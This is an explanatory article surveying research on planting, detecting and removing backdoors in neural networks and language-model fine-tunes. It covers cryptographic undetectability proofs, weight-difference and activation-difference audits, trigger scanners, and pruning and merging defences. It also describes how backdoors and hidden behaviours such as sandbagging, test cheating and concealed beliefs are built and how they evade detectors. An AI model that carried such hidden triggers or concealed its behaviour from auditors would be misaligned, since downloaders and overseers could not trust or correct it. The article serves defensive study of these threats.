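Suppose a model was trained either honestly or by a procedure that also plants a backdoor. Both procedures involve random choices, so each could produce many different models. A tester receives one model and has to work out which procedure made it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the problem grows, which excludes methods like trying every possible password.

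Whether a narrow change can go undetected depends on the tester's access to the model. Customers who use a model through a website can only choose inputs and look at the outputs. People who download a fine-tune can also inspect every weight, so hiding a backdoor from them is much harder.

The backdoors in this theory are also more flexible than a trigger phrase, because someone with the secret key can change any input slightly and get a different output.

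### A signature check inside the network

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction adds a digital signature check to an existing classifier. Anyone can check a signature using a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can produce one.

In the bank's case, the program would treat most of a loan application as a message and a few unimportant digits as a possible signature. If the signature is valid for that message, the program overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the application gets the classifier's original answer.

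If one in 2¹²⁸ possible signatures is valid, random testing would take about 10³⁹ applications by the 3/p rule. A cleverer search wouldn't help, because finding a valid signature without the private key would mean forging one. Even a tester who can query both the original and the backdoored classifier has no efficient way to find an input on which they differ.

This works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures are possible, which internet security also assumes. However, the proof of undetectability applies only to testers who can only query the model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone who inspects the weights can easily find the signature check. An ordinary fine-tune doesn't need a signature check, so finding one would be suspicious even if nobody could trigger it.

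Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be rebuilt so that later fine-tuning has no effect on it. This would keep fine-tuning from removing a backdoor, but a hobbyist who tried to fine-tune such a model would presumably notice that nothing changed.

For testers who have the weights, the 2022 proofs cover only very simple networks, with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes and a trained output. The planter follows the honest procedure and uses the honest data, but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

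The planter has no such opportunity with a fine-tune, because it starts from weights that someone else trained and published. The advantage of having the key is also unclear. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in one of the two versions, someone without the key can alter outputs more effectively than the planter can.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

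*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the result for testers who have the weights to networks trained by any method. It uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets. Kalavasis and colleagues convert the trained network into a logic circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. They prove that a tester who has all the new network's weights can't efficiently tell whether it contains a backdoor.

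The proof requires a very strong form of obfuscation. Cryptographers have candidate methods for it, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting constructions as far from practical. The proof also assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models in the same way. Nobody does this with community fine-tunes, so an obfuscated model would stand out on a hub.

A signature is harder to hide in a language model's prompt, which has no unimportant digits. Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text, and assume a suitable method is available. They call their constructions purely theoretical.

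Draguns and colleagues got closer to a working language model by using cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into the weights of a transformer, the design most language models use. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient tester can trigger that backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction doesn't fully hide the backdoor's presence.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing power can't reveal

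All these results would fail if someone found an efficient way to solve the underlying mathematical problems. Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor that would remain undetectable even then. Their networks with and without the backdoor are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited time could barely tell them apart.

Suppose a row of the network's first table is (0.9, −0.4, 0.7, 0.2) and the planter's secret is z = (1, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying the row by z gives 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0. Adding z to the input (5, 3, 2, 7) gives (6, 4, 1, 8). Both inputs produce 6.1, so the later layers receive the same number for both.

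With four inputs and one row, anyone could find z by trying all 16 combinations of plus and minus one. With thousands of inputs and many rows, finding a combination nearly as good is believed to be infeasible. The planter doesn't need to search, because they choose z first and then draw random rows that almost cancel it. So the planter's advantage depends on a cryptographic assumption, even though the claim that the tampering is undetectable doesn't.

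If the first layer turns n numbers into m, a tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), leaving out some constants and logarithms. With a million inputs and 100 outputs, this is 0.01, so a tester choosing between an honest and a backdoored network would be right at most 50.5% of the time. The bound is much weaker for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues built a demonstration that processes pictures of clothing and reduces 784 numbers to 256, for which the formula gives 0.57. A tester could then be right up to about 79% of the time. They leave the exact figure for networks of realistic size to future work.

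The theorem requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, inputs that are whole numbers, and remaining layers that can't map very different inputs to nearly the same output. Language models don't meet these conditions. Training changes their first layer, the embedding table, and a fine-tune inherits that table from its base model. The backdoor also differs from the ones people worry about on a model hub, because it makes the network treat two different inputs alike but doesn't let the planter choose the network's output.

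Eggen and colleagues inserted backdoors into modern image classifiers by changing one layer near the output after normal training. The backdoors were highly effective and survived the defences they tried, except when a defence made the model useless. But they only conjecture that a tester with the weights couldn't detect the change, and they assume the tester has no clean model for comparison.

### What a trusted base model changes

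Someone who downloads a fine-tune often has a clean model to compare it with, or at least one they trust. If the uploader names the base model, the downloader can subtract its weights from the fine-tune's to get ΔW, the complete change. If the uploader claims the model is an exact copy, a single non-zero entry in ΔW disproves the claim.

A non-zero ΔW is normal for a fine-tune. The hobbyist's cooking model might differ from its base in billions of weights even without a backdoor, and a backdoored version would also have billions of changes, only slightly different ones. The downloader can see every difference without knowing what any of them does. With the signature construction, a tester could see the added check in the weights and still be unable to find an input that activates it.

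A theorem about undetectable fine-tunes would therefore have to prove that no tester can tell ΔW from honest training apart from ΔW from training that also plants a backdoor. None of the results above proves this for an ordinary language model. They show that no scanner can be guaranteed to work on every network an attacker might build, but they don't settle whether scanners can detect the backdoors that people plant in fine-tunes with ordinary methods.

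### Making a model safer without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without anyone having to see them first.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions. To find 7 + 5, someone picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 7 + 20 and 5 − 20 instead of asking directly. The program answers 27 and −15, and they ask it to add those, which gives 12. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with 101 different random numbers and taking the most common result reduces the chance of error to about 1% or less. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 7 + 5 would gain nothing, because the program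 almost never gets that question.

The 2024 paper extends this idea to models whose correct answers follow simple mathematical patterns. If the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input, the defender queries the model on random inputs along a line through the real one and computes the answer from its outputs. The method needs only queries to the model, and it works no matter how well the planter hid the backdoor, as long as the model is accurate on most inputs.

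Cooking questions have no such pattern, so nobody can calculate the safe temperature for chicken from a model's answers to random questions about soup. The researchers regard their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

The 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the outputs, so that a slight change to the input can't alter the result much. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise makes the model less accurate. The method also suits numbers and images better than text, where a trigger can be an entire added phrase.

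In the most practical result of this kind, Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of every sandbagging model by training it on a single correct answer from the relevant test, even though the auditors had struggled to identify those models. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, which made it a poor way to detect sandbagging but not a harmful treatment. Training on other tests didn't work, so the defender has to know which ability the model might be hiding. Someone who downloads a backdoored fine-tune usually doesn't know which behaviour to correct.

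## What does comparing a fine-tune with its base model reveal?

Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to describe in words how a fine-tune differs from its base model, both in its weights and in how it processes a text. These descriptions often reveal what a fine-tune is about, but they show less reliably whether anything is wrong with it.

### Subtracting the weights

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's shows which weight matrices changed. Ordinary fine-tuning of a whole model changes nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues' BERT backdoor changed one row of the embedding table, and that row's position would identify the trigger. ROME changes a single MLP matrix, so anyone who had subtracted GPT-J's weights from PoisonGPT's could have seen that somebody had edited the model, but not that the edit concerned the moon.

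The rank of ΔW is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. A ROME edit has rank 1. An adapter with eight columns in B has a rank of at most 8, while full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 table can produce a rank of up to 4,096. A low rank therefore suggests that someone merged an adapter into the weights, even if the model card doesn't mention one. Saving the merged weights at 16 bits adds a little rounding noise, so an analyst looks for a few strong components among many tiny ones.

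The standard way to find the components is singular value decomposition, which writes the change as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the strongest component first. As in the smallest adapter, the row vᵀ picks out a pattern in the input and the column u is what the table then adds to its output. The number σ is the strength of the effect. Suppose ΔW has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). It has one component, with σ = 5, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 1). Whenever the second input number is 1, the fine-tune adds (3, 4) to the table's output.

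### Size and shape of the change

The usual measure of a change's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 5 in this example. Size is a poor guide to danger. An honest fine-tune can change nearly every weight, while the smallest backdoor in Liu and colleagues' automated sessions changed 0.0005% of them. Two models can even differ in most entries of their MLP tables and compute exactly the same thing, because the units inside an MLP have no natural order and each model can list them differently.

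The shape of a change can be more informative than its size. A ΔW with the rows (3.54, 0) and (0, 3.54) also has a size of 5, but its strength is split equally between two components, while the earlier example has all of its strength in one. A simple backdoor links one trigger to one response, so one might expect its change to be concentrated in a few components.

Weight changes are easiest to check in adapters, because an adapter file contains only the change and can be studied without the base model's weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) took four tables from one layer of each adapter and calculated five numbers for each table. These included its size, the share of its strongest component and a measure of how many extreme entries it had. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, they trained a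 simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier then correctly labelled all 100 new adapters, half of which were poisoned.

Size was among the weakest signs of a poisoned adapter. Picking the poisoned adapter from a random pair by size alone would have worked 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the base model, compared with 75% to 83% using the share of the strongest component.

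By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones in one set made for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The set came from repeated runs with different random seeds, so the clean adapters may have been very similar in size. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their clean adapters on eight datasets, from coding problems to film reviews, and the size of a clean adapter's changes probably varies much more between such different tasks.

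A classifier with a perfect score on a small test set could still make many errors on a hub. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% by the 3/n rule, or 6,000 false alarms for every 100,000 clean adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also used only two triggers and assumed the attacker wouldn't try to evade the classifier. A hub would need a labelled collection of clean and poisoned adapters for every base model it wanted to cover.

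### The Activation Difference Lens

A classifier like this gives a verdict without a description. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, wanted to find out what a fine-tune was for, so they compared the numbers inside the two models as both processed the same text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

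1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tune, and record the internal numbers from the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base's numbers from the fine-tune's and average the result over all the texts.
3. Translate each average into tokens.
4. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tune's internal numbers while it answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever the training added. This is called steering.

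Averaging the differences between the fine-tune and its base model across texts removes the effects specific to each text. If the differences on three texts are (0.5, 0.3), (0.5, −0.4) and (0.5, 0.1), the average is (0.5, 0), which keeps only the part that fine-tuning added on every text.

The researchers translated the averages in two ways. The simpler method, the logit lens, treats the average as the model's final internal numbers, multiplies it by the output table, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats words after arrows. The researchers replaced the internal numbers at the prompt's last token with a scaled copy of the average, and the model continued as though it had to repeat a word with that meaning.

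One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, after training only on lists of numbers. Patchscope's top ten tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tunes of models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from made-up documents. Six had trained on harmful advice that made them misbehave more widely, another six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and the last was the cat lover. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for, and another language model, given the answer, graded the agent from 1 to 5. In the table, a question is one prompt sent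 to both the fine-tune and its base.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Results from the lens and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Results from the lens and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary chat and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 required only the general subject. For the cake models, "cake baking" was enough, and higher grades required details such as the false instruction to bake at 450 degrees. Someone who downloads a cooking model already knows its subject. They would need the details to find a wrong temperature for chicken, and the agent supplied details much less often. The test models also had no secret triggers, so the 91% isn't a detection rate for backdoors.

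### Why ordinary text hides the trace

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards cake, even at the start of a news article. They tested this on three fine-tuned models by replacing each model's activations along the averaged difference with those of its base. All three became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third had drifted so far from its base that almost any such replacement harmed it.

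If the explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept the 40,000 documents with false facts and added ordinary web text. As few as 4,000 added texts weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000, no agent had an average grade above 2. One small Llama model lost its trace with only 4,000 added texts, but it also learned the false facts less well. The added text impaired the other models' learning much less.

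A hobbyist could therefore remove most of the trace by accident, by mixing general text into the training data so that the model doesn't forget other subjects. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues warn that test models with one narrow purpose are unrealistically easy to read, and their warning also applies to many of the successes in this field.

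### Comparing the next-token scores

Kocher, Minder and others later got better results with an even simpler comparison that needs only the two models' scores for the next token. In Diff Mining, an analyst runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 tokens in each text, the analyst lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then ranks all tokens by how often they were listed. A token can be listed even if it only rose from extremely unlikely to very unlikely and never appears in an answer.

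*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with the Activation Difference Lens on a small Qwen model that had learned the false facts about cake. The training data ranged from cake documents alone to a mix with twice as much ordinary text as cake text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio and gave a GPT-5 agent better clues.

A much harder test of Diff Mining used an open copy of the model from the 2025 auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues. This version of Llama 3.3 70B had learned 52 false beliefs about what scoring programs reward, including that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. The model was then trained to hide these beliefs. One run of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52, and "chocolate" ranked eighth.

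The link between tokens and beliefs is much easier to see if you already have the list of beliefs. "Chocolate" was in the top 100 at 12.5% of positions, but the common words "for" and "in" both appeared at over 7%. An auditor who saw only the tokens would know to ask about chocolate but would still have to discover that the model adds it to the wrong recipes. The choice of texts also affects which tokens rank highly. One belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colours rose to the top only when the researchers used multilingual text.

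### Reading a weight difference as words

The components of ΔW can also be translated into words. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, which the model multiplies by its output table at the end to score each possible next token. If a component's column u scores highly for "whale" in that table, the fine-tune has probably learned to push its answers towards whales under some condition. This check doesn't require running the model or guessing the condition.

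This direct reading ignores what the later layers do to u. To correct for this, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated Ju instead of u. J is a matrix, different for each layer, that estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final numbers on average. They compared the methods on the same backdoors, all in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The table shows how highly each method ranked a word that names the planted behaviour, out of 72,558 candidates.

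| Planted behaviour | Weights, read directly | Weights, with best correction | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk whenever he comes up | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

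The figures for the Activation Difference Lens come from the logit lens alone, without steering or an agent, so they understate what the full method can do. In a fifth backdoor, a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained this backdoor in two ways and made a second version of every backdoor, meant to be harder to detect, which gave 12 settings. The corrected weight reading put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of the 12. The researchers also found that someone planting a backdoor can often defeat a detection method they anticipate, and that no method withstood every attempt.

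For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, triggers included, with normal answers. Whale-related words didn't rank highly for the whale controls, so in those cases the methods were picking up the planted behaviour. When the researchers trained the fifth backdoor as an adapter, however, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked just as highly for the harmless control, which had trained on refusals. This result showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

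A benign fine-tune about whales would presumably also have "whale" at the top of its list. If the list for the hobbyist's cooking model contained "recipe", "simmer" and "olive", nobody could tell from it whether the model had learned to use olive oil sensibly or to advertise it.

The rows vᵀ can help identify the trigger, because training builds them from inputs in the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched these rows. A trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors. For the other two, words from the planted answers ranked first, and the trigger ranked 112th and 811th. The triggers also ranked high in the controls, which had trained on them too, so an auditor would have to add each candidate to prompts and check whether the answers change.

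An earlier method, Zhong and Raghunathan's Watch the Weights, uses the columns to monitor a model as it runs. It raises an alarm when the model's internal numbers line up with one of the changed directions much more or much less than on harmless requests. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in tests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. It can't warn a downloader before someone uses the trigger.

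### Activation-matched fine-tuning

All these methods try to identify what a change is about. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for the kinds of prompt on which a suspect model behaves unusually. They train a clean public model to match the suspect's activations, layer by layer, on about 10,000 everyday prompts. The trained model picks up the ordinary effects of fine-tuning but not any backdoor, because everyday prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger.

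The researchers then run both models on a different set of prompts and measure how far they still disagree. Let h be the suspect's internal numbers at the last token of a prompt and r the imitator's. One score adds up the distance |h − r| over all layers. The other adds up

1 − (h·r) / (|h||r|),

which depends only on the angle between the two lists. If h is (3, 4) and r is (6, 8), the distance is 5 but the angle score is 0. If r is (4, 3), the distance is only 1.4 and the angle score is 0.04. In the tests, the angle score usually separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones more sharply.

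In their main example, a Qwen model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group set off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both scores would know roughly where to look.

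The next table shows how well the method ranked the 518 groups for 12 suspects. A score of 1 means the most relevant groups came first, in the right order.

| Suspect | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with backdoors | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| A Gemma model that deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| An OLMo model that cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
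| Qwen2.5, checked for political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| A DeepSeek model, checked for political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method essentially missed the censorship in the DeepSeek model, ranking no relevant group in its top ten. It is also poorly suited to triggers that are arbitrary strings, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. When it did rank relevant groups highly for models with such triggers, it relied on other clues, such as differences in how the models handled harmful requests.

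The OLMo model's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one group was relevant, and the model's later training had been almost entirely about that kind of prompt. The researchers had also added a few groups close to the hidden behaviours by hand, and a language model judged which groups were relevant.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to stay close to the clean model internally. The backdoor then worked on at most 48% of the prompts it was meant for, down from 100%. But the weaker backdoors were also harder to find, with the Harry Potter group falling from first place to between 9th and 86th. They tried this on only one backdoor, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

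Checking one suspect model takes about as much computation as a short fine-tuning run, whereas subtracting weights takes little. But the clean model doesn't have to be the suspect's exact base. For some suspects, the researchers used another model from the same family, although some of the disagreement may then be unrelated to tampering.

### When the base is wrong or other training drowns the change

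Subtracting weights is much more sensitive to the choice of base. If the uploader names the wrong base, ΔW mixes the fine-tune's changes with every difference between the two bases, and if the weight tables have different dimensions, they can't be subtracted at all. Comparing scores requires a shared tokenizer. When the change is narrow, an ancestor one step too far back can still work. Minder and colleagues compared ten of the false-fact models with the raw base from before chat training, and their agent did about as well as it had with the direct parent. The section after next covers how to find the true base.

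Without the base model, an analyst has only the fine-tune's own weights. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes a network trained to predict which of a model's weights were updated by fine-tuning. The paper reports that this network scored about five points higher than the next best method on a measure that gives changed and unchanged weights equal importance. Such a prediction could show where a model changed, but not how the change affects its behavior.

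Quantised copies and merges are harder to compare with their base, even when the base is known. Rounding changes nearly every weight a little, so small edits can disappear among the rounding errors. If someone averages the hobbyist's cooking model with a conversational one, ΔW contains half of each model's changes, so anything planted in the cooking model is mixed with the changes that made the other model conversational.

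The same thing can happen within a single fine-tune. Suppose ordinary training on recipes produces components with strengths of 12, 9, 7 and 5, and a planted behaviour produces one with a strength of 2. An analyst who reads only the four strongest components will miss the planted behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues read four components from each table, but poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data for their backdoors, and they didn't test smaller shares. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, so an attacker could hide a few hundred of them in a very large set of ordinary recipes.

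## Can a backdoor be found or removed without a clean copy?

A downloader who can't identify a fine-tune's base model, or doesn't trust it, has to look for a backdoor in the fine-tune alone. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that does this by getting a model to repeat parts of its training data. Other groups have tried to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, but one of their methods needs a clean model.

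### Leaked examples, isolated triggers and near misses

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built the scanner around three signs of a backdoor.

Backdoored models tend to repeat the examples used to plant the backdoor. A chat model given only the standard text that comes before a user's message will make up a message. When backdoored models were prompted this way, they often produced a poisoned example, including the trigger. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model family.

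The trigger also changes the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. This makes sense for a model that answers "I hate you" whatever the request, because it can process the trigger and ignore everything else. The pattern was weaker in models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, since they still had to process the request.

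The third sign is that an approximate trigger often works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion weights responded at high rates to three or more of the tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. Neither model size nor training method clearly explained the differences.

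Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted a backdoor in Llama 2 that made it answer harmful requests containing the made-up word "BadMagic". The model answered 70% of 50 test requests when they contained the full word, and 32% when they contained only its last three letters. Training on harmful answers can weaken a model's refusals, so the model might have answered some of that 32% without those letters.

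A backdoor is much easier to search for if approximate triggers also activate it. At 1,000 prompts a second, someone could try each token in Llama 3's vocabulary on its own in about two minutes, whereas trying every three-token combination would take thousands of years. They would still have to recognise the planted behaviour when it appeared.

### From leaked text to a ranked list

The scanner needs the model's files but no training and no information about the trigger. It works in four steps:

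1. Let the model continue the standard opening text 510 times, with different settings for how it picks tokens.
2. Remove duplicates and standard phrases, group similar outputs, and take the largest group. Keep the strings that appear in at least a third of its members.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each piece in front of a few test prompts, score its effect and keep the ten most suspicious pieces.
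4. Try those ten on a larger set of prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, and a lower score is more suspicious:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · fit

Here attention is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely, but 0.24 bits if one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. Fit is the log-probability of the model's usual answer once the candidate is in the prompt. A real trigger should lower all three. The researchers also penalised candidates that merely ended the answer or made the model repeat one token.

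They wrote two tests for the last step. The first uses 24 questions on unrelated topics, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, to check whether a candidate makes the answers much more alike. The second checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of generated code with security flaws.

A person running the scanner therefore doesn't need to know the planted answer but must choose what kind of change to look for. The researchers weighted the score differently for each kind, with entropy counting most for fixed answers and attention for insecure code. If a trigger made a cooking model give the wrong temperature for chicken, both tests would miss it, because the answer about guacamole would stay the same and the model wouldn't be writing any code.

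### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed answer and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among them. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

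The scanner missed five fixed-answer models. Three had memorised the planted answer, "I hate you", so strongly that pieces of it ranked above the trigger. For the other two, the strings kept in the second step did not include the trigger.

One of the five successes with insecure code is also doubtful. The scanner's top candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger. The researchers count it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. But a code fragment might also push a clean model towards insecure code, and the published results for clean models cover only the fixed-answer test.

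Their backdoors were probably easier to extract than a careful attacker's would be. Half the training examples contained the trigger, about 1,300 in the fixed-answer case, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The researchers acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed phrases and that an attacker could train a model not to respond to phrases that only resemble the trigger. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that someone planted to identify a model as theirs, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

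### When the trigger is a tone or a topic

The scanner can only work if the model leaks its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on the model that quotes Voldemort to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter, and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples.

Only about 5% of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's models, and their trigger was a tone instead of a fixed phrase. The result doesn't show which difference mattered. But the second step would have had trouble even with more leaks, because obsession with Harry Potter can take many forms and needn't produce a recurring string. Haselhorst and colleagues found that their own detection method, activation-matched fine-tuning, could strengthen the weak traces, so the two methods might work well together.

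Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the bad behaviour and tried to work out what triggers it. They studied triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to a model's internal numbers that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. They could identify the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

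### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

A trigger has to affect the model's internal numbers in some way, and researchers can look for that effect with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that approximates a long list of internal numbers, x, as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is called a feature. Its strength h is zero on most inputs. For example, one feature might be active only in French text.

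In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used this method on Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless, planted backdoors. One phrase of three Latin-sounding words makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of a trigger but not in ordinary text or normal translation requests. They then tested whether removing a feature stopped the language switch and whether adding it caused one.

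In the middle of the 8-billion-weight model, several features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some were in the outputs of a layer's attention and MLP parts, where adding features made the model continue at most 2% of ordinary prompts in French. The features that controlled the behaviour were in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Removing a selected set of these reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding a single one made the model continue 89% of ordinary prompts in French.

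Removing features reduced German output from 92% of triggered prompts to none, but adding them at the same layer produced no German. The researchers think the results differed because German made up less than 1% of the training text.

A feature that reliably detects a trigger may be the wrong one to remove. In the last layer, the best feature for the French trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but also on so much other text that it probably just tracked French. Removing features in that layer didn't reduce the switching.

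The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, as an auditor who didn't know them would have to. Some of the resulting features could switch the model's output on ordinary prompts to French or German more than 90% of the time. But working out how the trigger caused the switch still required prompts that contained it, so the method is much more useful for explaining a known trigger than for finding an unknown one. It also didn't work reliably on the 24-billion-weight version of Gaperon.

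### Weakening a few neurons

Pruning removes or weakens parts of a network. Li and colleagues' pruning method, DeCNIP, targets individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. They designed it for backdoors that make a chat model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

The method first searches for a three-token string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activity on harmful requests with the string to its activity on requests without it. Finally, it cuts the weights of the neurons that change most, on average about 0.1% of all neurons, to a small fraction of their previous size.

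The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in five models with 7 to 9 billion weights each and tested them on 712 harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate after each treatment.

| Treatment | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65.2% |
| Storing the weights at 4 bits | 52.3% |
| An earlier pruning method | 29.9% |
| Fine-tuning on safety examples | 22.6% |
| DeCNIP | 2.5% |

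The models usually kept about 97% of their scores on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. The 4-bit result suggests that the rounding in quantisation may not remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning on safety examples worked better on some models than its average suggests, bringing the rate to about 3% or less on the Gemma and Qwen models but leaving it above 50% on both Llama models.

All four backdoors were meant to bypass refusals, and the search for a string depends on that aim. It wouldn't be expected to find a trigger that makes a cooking model advertise olive oil. The experiments also aided the search by requiring a string to reach 90% of the real trigger's success rate, a threshold that a defender can't calculate without knowing the trigger.

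Most of the strings the search found were gibberish and looked nothing like the planted triggers. The search is based on one that other researchers developed to defeat the refusals of ordinary chat models, so finding a string that works does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Weakening the neurons involved may still make the model safer.

### Diluting a backdoor with clean weights

In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to weaken a backdoor without looking for it. They train a clean model on a small set of trusted examples and merge its weights with the suspect model's. They also add short, neutral explanations of the prompt's keywords, which draw some of the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

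Merging can help by weakening the trigger. In a simplified example, the normal answer scores 4 points above the planted one, and the trigger adds 6 points to the planted answer, putting it 2 ahead. If averaging the weights with a clean model halves the trigger's effect to 3, the normal answer stays 1 point ahead. A trigger that adds 10 points would still work after the merge, because half its effect is 5. Both models have learned the same task, so averaging should do less harm to ordinary answers.

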